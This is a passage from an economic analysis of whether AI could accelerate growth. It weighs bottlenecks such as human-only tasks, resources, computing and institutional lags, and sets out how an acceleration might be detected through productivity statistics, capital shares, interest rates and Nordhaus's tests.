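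A kindergarten looks after children while their parents work, which matters less to output if machines do the parents' jobs. It also helps to bring the children up, and many parents may insist on a person for that. Factories and power stations would also run without night care for dementia patients, but families value it highly. A machine might be able to watch over and lift a patient but not offer the comfort of a familiar person. Better medicine could remove much of the need for this care by preventing dementia.

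A task can limit growth even if only consumers value it and producers don't need it. GDP measures what people buy, and Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo's equation for output combines production with consumers' tastes. If people came to care about almost nothing except human company, producing more of everything else would add little to real income. Whether these tasks limit growth depends on the share of spending they would attract as everything else became cheap.

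### When buyers or the law insist on a person

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. Few people, Restrepo suggests, would insist on a human therapist if an AI system could do everything the world's best therapists do, knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour. Restrepo also suggests that few would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor. On this view, machines can make up for not being human by doing the job much better, though this takes a lot of computing.

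Thompson and colleagues reply with the example of sport, where spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. More computing would not enable a machine to provide that. But they also argue that growth does not require machines to do everything. If the remaining human work is supplementary, machines need only do a set of tasks that can sustain growth on its own.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects demand to move to the relational sector, where human involvement is part of a product's value. One reason is that people want exclusive things that give them status. Measured growth could then stay low even if the economy changed very fast. If 90% of spending went to human services growing by 0.5% a year and 10% to machine-made goods growing by 30%, GDP would grow by about 3.5%, while output of those goods would double in under three years.

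Survey evidence suggests that people firmly object to machines in only a limited range of work. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a study by Simon Friis and James Riley, who asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of 940 occupations. Participants supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI, and 58% if AI could do the job better and more cheaply than people. Better performance made no difference for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. The question was hypothetical, and people may choose differently when a human costs them ten times as much.

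The weak-link formula gives the ceiling that such preferences would put on income. The table assumes that σ is 0.3, that labour starts with 58% of income (as in 2023), that everything except the remaining human work becomes free, and that people do not get better at that work.

| Today's human work that stays human | Highest income if workers stay in their old tasks (today = 1) | Highest income if all workers move to the remaining tasks | Years of 10% growth needed to reach the higher ceiling |
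|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1.8 | 4.4 | 15 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 9 | 23 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 91 | 47 |
| 1% | 9 | 910 | 71 |

In the first row, every occupation that lacked support in the survey stays human permanently, and all occupations have equal weight. Even then, income could more than quadruple if workers moved into the remaining human occupations. If they didn't, income could not quite double, an increase that steady growth of 2% would produce in about 30 years. Growth could therefore stay ordinary if a large share of occupations were protected and workers did not move into them. But over 30 years labour can move even if no worker changes jobs, because many of today's workers will retire and new ones can train for the remaining tasks.

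Laws can reserve work for people even when buyers would accept a machine. If machines worked thousands of times faster than the people overseeing them, a rule that a person must approve every decision could hold back a whole economy. Growiec and Prettner (2026) agree in *The Economics of p(doom)* that such a rule would severely limit growth, but they doubt that it could last, because firms that gave up human approval would outcompete those that kept it.

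Countries that restrict automation risk losing customers to foreign rivals in industries that sell across borders, such as software and manufacturing, so they face strong pressure to loosen their rules. The pressure is weaker for courts, schools and nursing homes, which have little foreign competition. A permanent legal limit on automation is therefore most plausible in local services, and its effect on growth would depend on how much of people's spending eventually went to those services.

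### Land, energy and materials

A scarce input can limit output just as a task that still needs people can. Suppose land and minerals receive 5% of income, their supply is fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is 0.3. Even with unlimited amounts of everything else, output could rise to only 3.6 times its starting level. Growth of 10% a year would reach that ceiling in about 13 years. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals as an input that might hold back growth regardless of AI.

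Few inputs are this rigid. Mines can use poorer ores, factories can recycle, and designers can use less of a scarce metal or replace it. Even at the ceiling, output can grow as new ideas let each unit of the fixed input produce more. Scarcity therefore limits the level of income, and it limits growth only once the economy is near that limit.

Resource limits are a weak reason to expect that growth cannot accelerate before it reaches them. The Foundation for American Innovation essay quotes the historian Ian Morris, who observes that another century of world growth at its usual 3.5% would make output about 30 times as large, and that the resources people now use could not support this. Growth of 10% would reach the same output in 36 years. If resources ran out at that level of output, they would end ordinary growth too, only later. The limit does give reason to expect large changes in what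 the economy uses.

Energy supplies leave more room for growth than supplies of many materials do. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, and sunlight delivers several thousand times as much to the Earth's surface. Heat could become a problem before energy runs short. If nuclear plants supplied a hundred times today's energy use, the heat released would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. If energy use rose in step with output, it would reach that level in 48 years at 10% annual growth and in more than two centuries at 2%.

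In the nearer term, power stations, grids and cooling equipment take time to build. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge these limits, along with the difficulty of making chips smaller, but assume that enough investment can overcome them. That assumption is plausible for obstacles that money can remove, but it gives little indication of how many years construction would take.

### Computing and the time experiments take

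Other limits apply directly to the growth rate. In Restrepo's model, once machines do all bottleneck work, output grows exactly as fast as the economy's total computing power. If computers also do research, growth is higher:

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β),

where β here measures how quickly ideas get harder to find (it is not the automated share). Bloom and colleagues put this at 3.1 for the whole US economy in the published version of their study, slightly below the 3.4 in their 2017 working paper. With a β of 3.1, output grows about 1.3 times as fast as computing power.

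Growth in this model never becomes infinite, because the model assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. The result depends on that assumption. If higher output paid for more chip factories and chip research, computing power would accelerate too.

Progress in chips may slow. Thompson and colleagues report that the performance of ordinary processors per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips, which AI uses, kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Still, even if total computing power grew by only 8% a year, Restrepo's formula gives output growth of about 11%. For output growth to stay at 2%, slower progress in chips would have to cut the growth of computing power to about 1.5% a year.

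Experiments take time that money can't always shorten. If each generation of a technology doubles productivity and needs ten years of testing, productivity can grow at most 7% a year from that technology. With five years of testing, the limit is 15%. Running more tests in parallel could make each generation better, but the next one would still have to wait for the results. This kind of limit rules out explosive growth but allows growth several times today's rate.

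### How fast organisations can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They treat this as a starting point for asking whether computer simulations could replace some trials, or whether regulators could work differently.

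*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes lags of decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Its argument could describe two different obstacles, one of which is a lag that delays the acceleration without preventing it. If firms always switch a task to machines 20 years after machines become cheaper, each round of the loop between automation and research takes longer, so the acceleration comes later and more slowly.

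The other obstacle is a limit on how much work firms can automate in a year, which could hold growth down for as long as it lasted. By the formula for effective labour, with σ at 0.3, growth of 10% a year requires firms to automate 7% of the remaining human tasks each year, or about half of them per decade. Growth of 30% requires 21% a year, or about nine tenths per decade. In the past, firms automated 1.7% a year, or about a sixth per decade. If the need to reorganise companies, retrain workers and rewrite rules always kept automation close to that past rate, growth would stay close to normal however capable the machines became.

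China's economy grew by about 10% a year for a sustained period, which is some evidence that societies can reorganise faster. The Foundation for American Innovation essay objects that China was catching up from a low base, and compares faster growth in a rich country to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour. It doubts that present institutions could survive growth of 30%. Starting from a low base let China copy technology that richer countries already used, but it is less clear that a low base makes it easier for people to change jobs and move to new cities. China's record therefore weakens the case for an institutional limit below 10%, but offers little evidence about 30%.

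Cost can also slow the switch to automation. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues, which found that for some tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This delay shrinks as systems become easier to adapt to small jobs.

Political resistance may grow as automation speeds up. Restrepo finds that wages adjust smoothly if a shortage of computing holds automation back, because workers have time to move between tasks. If computing is plentiful and each new ability spreads immediately, workers' wages can drop suddenly, and they are certain to do so when machines take over the last task that uses their skills. People facing such losses have a strong reason to demand restrictions. But removing a weak link is worth more when fewer are left, so keeping those restrictions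 would also mean forgoing larger gains. None of these growth models describes the politics that would decide which pressure wins.

### A rise that fades

The Foundation for American Innovation essay expects AI to speed up growth, possibly by a lot, but only temporarily. It draws on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that US productivity has risen by a roughly constant amount each year, which means its percentage growth rate falls over time. He finds a single break in this pattern, around 1930, after electricity had spread.

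Suppose productivity now rises each year by a fixed amount, equal to 2% of today's level, and AI triples that amount. Growth jumps to 6%, then falls to 2% after 33 years and 1.5% after 50. After 50 years, productivity is four times today's level, compared with twice today's level without AI. Growth would accelerate sharply and then return to its ordinary rate, even if no human task or scarce material held it back.

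The historical pattern gives only limited support to this forecast. Philippon's longer series for Britain has breaks in the late 17th century and around 1830, and the yearly gain increased at each one. In the example, growth fades because AI causes only one break. If AI also did research, it could bring the next break much sooner, and the fading would depend on whether ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

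## How could an early acceleration be detected?

The growth rate is the most direct evidence of an acceleration, but it varies so much from year to year that a slow acceleration could stay hidden for decades. Other quantities might change earlier, including the automation rate, the capital share and long-term interest rates, though each can also change for reasons unrelated to automation.

### Telling 2.3% from 2.0%

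In Charles Jones's slides, published on 1 May 2026, growth in the slow simulation rises from 2.0% to 2.3% over 20 years. Actual US growth varies far more from year to year. Annual growth ranged from 0.6% to 5.3% during the 1960s, according to *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* (2025) on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It was −2.6% in 2020, 5.8% in 2021 and about 2% in each of the next three years, according to FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2025).

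The standard deviation, which measures how far growth in a typical year is from the average, is 2.2 percentage points for those fourteen years, or 1.6 points without the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. If we round the standard deviation to 2 points and assume each year's growth is independent of the others, the average over n years has a standard error of 2/√n points, or 0.45 points for 20 years.

A rise in average growth from 2.0% to 2.3% over 20 years is only two thirds of a standard error. Economists usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as more than chance. Even if the rise were real and lasted the whole 20 years, a conventional test would detect it about one time in ten. Detecting it four times out of five would take around 350 years of data.

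The acceleration in the slow simulation is even harder to detect, because growth doesn't reach 2.3% until the end of the 20 years. The table uses the income gains from Jones's May slides.

| Years observed | Income relative to the old trend | Extra growth per year, on average | Standard error | Extra growth in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% higher | 0.20 points | 0.45 points | 0.4 |
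| 40 | 15% higher | 0.35 points | 0.32 points | 1.1 |
| 60 | 38% higher | 0.54 points | 0.26 points | 2.1 |

This test has about an even chance of detecting the acceleration after 60 years. In the fast simulation, growth starts at 4.7%, so it would stand out from a 2% trend within about three years.

Looking at the level of income instead of its growth rate helps only if income tends to return to its trend, as it did after the Great Depression. If a bad year instead lowers income permanently, the errors add up, and after 20 years income is typically about 9% above or below its expected level. A gain of 4% is then less than half of the normal variation. If income normally stays within about 3% of its trend, a gain of 4% would still be unremarkable, but the 15% gain after 40 years would be obvious.

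Drawing that conclusion requires knowing the slope of the trend. Extending the US trends of 1870–1929 and 1929–2007 for 20 years gives income levels 10% apart, so the choice of trend affects the comparison more than the 4% gain does.

The calculation is also too optimistic because fast and slow years come in long runs. Average growth fell by about 0.7 percentage points after 1973 and stayed lower for two decades. That change is more than twice as large as a rise from 2.0% to 2.3%, so someone who saw growth of 2.3% for 20 years could not tell a lasting acceleration from another run of fast years.

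Professional forecasters also have difficulty detecting changes in productivity growth. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) compares their ten-year forecasts with actual growth. They had raised their forecast to 2.5% a year by 2004, just as the computer boom was ending and growth was falling to 1.3%. By 2023 they had lowered it to 1.3%, when productivity growth may have been picking up again.

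### What the statistics miss

When a company adopts a new technology, it retrains its staff, reorganises their work and cleans up its data. This effort is an investment, but national accounts record most of it as an ordinary cost, so the company seems to use more labour for the same output. When the investment later raises output, the statistics overstate productivity growth because they omit the asset behind the increase.

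Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips below its true path and later climbs above it. In 2021 they estimated that US TFP would have been about 16% higher at the end of 2017 if it had included the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software.

The J-curve could easily hide the start of a slow acceleration. If unrecorded investment rises from 1% to 3% of output over ten years, measured growth is 0.2 points a year too low during that decade. But unrecorded investment cannot hide an acceleration indefinitely, because hiding 0.3 points of growth a year for 40 years would require it to rise by about 12% of output.

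Price statistics can miss growth too. To measure real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If an AI service becomes twice as useful at the same price and statisticians treat it as the same product, its measured real output does not change. Suppose people spend 1% of their income on such services and quality improves by 50% a year. The statistics then understate real growth by almost half a percentage point a year. This error hides an acceleration only if it grows. If the price index has always missed half a point a year, measured growth is too low in every decade, but a rise in growth still shows.

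Early figures also change as better data arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) gives the growth in output per hour over the year to the third quarter as 2.1%. Its *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026) puts growth for the same period at 2.4%. In the slow simulation, growth takes 20 years to rise by as much as this revision of 0.3 percentage points.

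### Technologies that wait until they pay

The Industrial Revolution was the last great acceleration, and historians long overestimated how fast it began. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole put the growth of British output at about 3% a year between 1801 and 1831. Later work by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered this to about 2%. Much of the remaining growth came from a larger population, so income per person rose by only about half a percent a year. Cotton and iron grew very fast, but the earlier estimates gave them too much weight in the economy as a whole.

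An observer in 1800 who judged Britain by its cotton mills could have thought the economy was growing much faster than it was. One who looked only at average income would have seen little sign of what the mills would lead to. People could make the same two mistakes about AI if it transforms software long before it affects most other work.

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott built a model in 2002 in which an acceleration gives no early sign in output at all. The economy has an old technology that needs land and a new one that needs only capital and labour. The new technology improves steadily from the start, but firms ignore it until

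A ≥ (r/α)^α · (w/(1−α))^(1−α).

Firms adopt the new technology once its productivity (A) reaches what one unit of output would cost if A were 1. That amount depends on the cost of using capital (r), the wage (w) and the share of costs that goes to capital (α). If A starts at half the required level and improves by 1.2% a year while costs stay the same, nobody uses the new technology for 58 years. Once firms adopt it, growth no longer depends on the fixed supply of land, and income per person starts to rise.

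Trammell and Korinek describe a similar delay for robots. In their example, investors can buy either equipment for workers or robots that replace workers, and the price of a robot never changes. Robots become worth building once capital per worker exceeds α/(1−α) times the price of a robot that replaces one worker. With α at one third, the threshold is half that price.

The United States has roughly $420,000 of capital per worker, by the figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use. If that grows by 2% a year, robots that cost $1 million each become worthwhile after about eight years, and robots that cost $2 million after about 43. Growth and the labour share stay constant until robots become worthwhile, after which growth keeps rising and the labour share falls towards zero. Past growth would not help predict the change, but forecasters could estimate roughly when it would happen from the price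 of robots, even before anyone buys them.

### The automation rate and the capital share

In the slow simulation, the automation rate gives little early warning of an acceleration, even though automation drives the acceleration in task models. The equations that Jones and Tonetti published on 29 March 2026 imply that the rate rises only from about 1.4% a year to 1.7% by 2060, so it barely increases before growth does.

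A rise in the yearly automation rate from 1.4% to 1.7% would be impossible to see by asking a language model about 100 to 150 tasks in each industry. By that method's estimate, people did 19% of tasks in 2023. After five years, the higher rate would reduce the number of human tasks by about 0.3 in every 100. A sudden break would be easier to detect. If firms automated 10% of the remaining cognitive tasks each year and cognitive work made up half of what people do, the human share would fall to about 14% in five years, compared with 17% at the usual rate. Even that difference is only three tasks in 100, so a reliable measure would need direct records of how people spend their working hours.

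A rising capital share is an imperfect sign of acceleration. In the Jones and Tonetti baseline, the share settles near 36% even if growth eventually explodes. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines can build more machines without human help, but consumer goods still need labour in a way that keeps labour's share of income constant, even if consumption grows very fast.

The capital share can also rise without an unusual change in automation, for example if companies gain the power to charge higher prices or if housing rents increase. A rise in the share is stronger evidence of an acceleration if the automation rate goes up at the same time.

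Computing's share of income has fallen since 2000, and a rise might be an earlier sign of acceleration. If the rise lasted, it would suggest that computers were taking over tasks fast enough to outweigh the fall in computing prices. A temporary rise could just mean that companies were building data centres in the hope of future profits.

### What investors expect

Heavy investment in AI shows that some people expect large returns, but they may be wrong. Building a data centre also adds to GDP straight away, whether or not anyone uses it productively. So an investment boom can raise measured growth for a few years without any acceleration in productivity. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) cites a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which spending by large American technology firms, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expected GDP growth, though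 the uncertainty around that estimate is large.

Interest rates could reveal the expectations of many more investors. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the idea that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. Borrowers then have to offer a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In the simplest version,

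r = ρ + γ·g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

The yield on a 30-year bond depends on expectations for all 30 years, so it can rise well before growth does. Suppose investors think growth may jump from 2% to 30% after 20 years. The table applies the same equation to several degrees of confidence in that jump.

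| Probability of the jump | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

Bond yields would rise unmistakably if investors were nearly certain of an acceleration, but a 10% chance of one adds only a third of a percentage point. A bond pays the same amount whether or not growth accelerates, and investors value that payment most if growth stays ordinary and they do not become rich. The yield therefore depends mainly on the ordinary future until investors are fairly sure of an acceleration. In the slow simulation, where income is 4% above trend after 20 years, the 20-year real rate calculated from the equation is only 0.2 percentage points higher.

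Using yields on inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, and that higher ten-year rates have tended to precede faster growth over the next ten years. Econbrowser found a weaker connection among American forecasters, whose expectations for productivity and real rates did not move together for most of the past three decades.

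Expectations of fast growth don't always raise interest rates. If AI makes future income more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. New products could also keep extra income valuable enough that people still want to save. Fear of human extinction raises rates too, because people save less when they doubt they will live to use the money, so high rates alone don't show that people expect fast growth.

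Recent evidence from bond markets goes against the simple prediction that yields rise when investors expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

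In the simplest model, such a fall means that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. But they acknowledge other possible explanations. Good news about AI might make government debt safer by improving the public finances, or shift income to rich households that save more of it.

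The gains may also go mostly to people who own shares, while those who set the price of safe bonds expect to lose out. Caleb Maresca models such an economy in a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by contrast, the interest rate settles at about 35% after AI raises growth to 30%. If both outcomes are possible, low yields do not show that investors expect ordinary growth.

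Rates have risen since the pandemic. Estimates of the neutral real rate, the one that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, are above their 2019 levels in all eleven advanced economies that Haver Analytics tracks. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate inside the Federal Reserve about AI's effect on this rate. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects AI to raise it, while Stephen Miran argued when he was a governor that tariffs and other fiscal policies were lowering it. Because so many things affect the rate, a rise of half a point is weak evidence of AI's effect. One encouraging precedent is that real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, as Matthew Klein notes in the economics newsletter The Overshoot.

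### Nordhaus's six tests

The most systematic attempt to detect an approaching acceleration is Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year and looked for early signs of it in American data, mostly up to 2014.

In the model behind the tests, as information technology gets cheaper, firms use so much more of it that its share of income grows. In one simulation, machines improve by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years, and it passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%.

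| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result in the January 2017 draft |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising capital share | Positive: 80% by about 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Rising share of information technology in the capital stock | Positive: 80% more than a century away |
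| Fast productivity growth in industries that use information technology | Negative |

The last test checks whether bad measurement is hiding an acceleration. If computers and software were improving much faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that buy them would appear to produce more and more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad increase of this kind. The test cannot rule out unrecorded improvements in things consumers use directly, such as mobile phones.

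Nordhaus also used data on 89 categories of spending since 1929 to check whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products that were rapidly getting cheaper. They were shifting it slightly away from these products, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, a small version of the Baumol effect.

Nordhaus concluded that, overall, the singularity was not near. A journal published a later version of his paper, Nordhaus (2021). *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of that version, also concludes that the singularity is not near and will not happen before 2100.

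With newer data, the first test looks more negative, because Gechert and colleagues' corrected average is 0.3. The second is no longer clearly negative, because productivity growth has recovered from its low point, though only to about its long-run average.

The third test is still positive. Workers in US businesses outside farming received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The other 47.3% includes more than the return on machines and buildings. If that share keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the trend Nordhaus used, it will reach 80% in the mid-2090s.

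But the trend is very sensitive to the period used to measure it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the labour share at 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025, then a record low. If the share kept falling at the recent rate of 1.1 points in three quarters, the date would come forward to about 2048. Some of the recent fall may come from revisions, and some from high profits. Nonfinancial companies' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

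The tests have a larger weakness if tasks are essential. In Nordhaus's model, growth can explode only if the elasticity is above 1, but in the Jones and Tonetti model it can explode with σ at 0.3 and a nearly constant capital share. An economy on that path would fail two of the six tests until very late. A straight-line projection also gives a date that is too late if the process is speeding up.

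### American data in late 2026

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are erratic, and the increase over the whole year was 2.4%. The table gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' averages for longer periods.

| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% a year |
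| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| 2019 to 2026 | 2.3% a year |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous twelve years, but chance could explain the difference. Average annual growth rose by 0.8 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.7 points even if annual growth has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. Growth since 2019 has not been faster than the average for the whole period since 1947.

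The industry figures are inconclusive. Productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0% over the latest year, which would be remarkable if it lasted, but in manufacturing it fell by 0.1%. Income per person grew by just 1.8%, according to FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026), based on the first estimate for the third quarter.

These figures are enough to reject the fast simulation as a description of the years since 2020. Growth in that simulation averages about 5% between 2020 and 2024, but actual growth averaged 1.8%, nearly four standard errors lower. The figures are not enough to distinguish the slow simulation from steady growth of 2%, or to rule out a later switch to the fast path. Economists in a survey covered by InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* do not expect such a switch soon. Their median forecast for GDP growth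 was 2.5% a year through 2030, although they were confident that AI would improve greatly.

AI use has grown more visibly than productivity. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The news site TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* gives the latest Census figure, reported in December, as a quarter. Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the share for late 2025 and early 2026 rises from 18% to 32% when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by number of employees.

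Comparisons of firms' AI use with earlier years are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. It used to ask whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, but since November 2025 it has asked about use in any business function, such as marketing or accounting (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of the apparent jump in AI use in 2025 may come from the new wording.

Adoption is a poor measure of the automation rate, because a firm counts as a user whether it has automated a whole department or one employee occasionally drafts letters with a chatbot. Even large savings in working time could be hard to detect in the national figures. If AI saved a tenth of all working hours at firms that employ 32% of workers, output per hour in the whole economy would rise by a little over 3%. Spread over three years, this would add about one percentage point a year to productivity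 growth, which is roughly the standard error of a three-year average.
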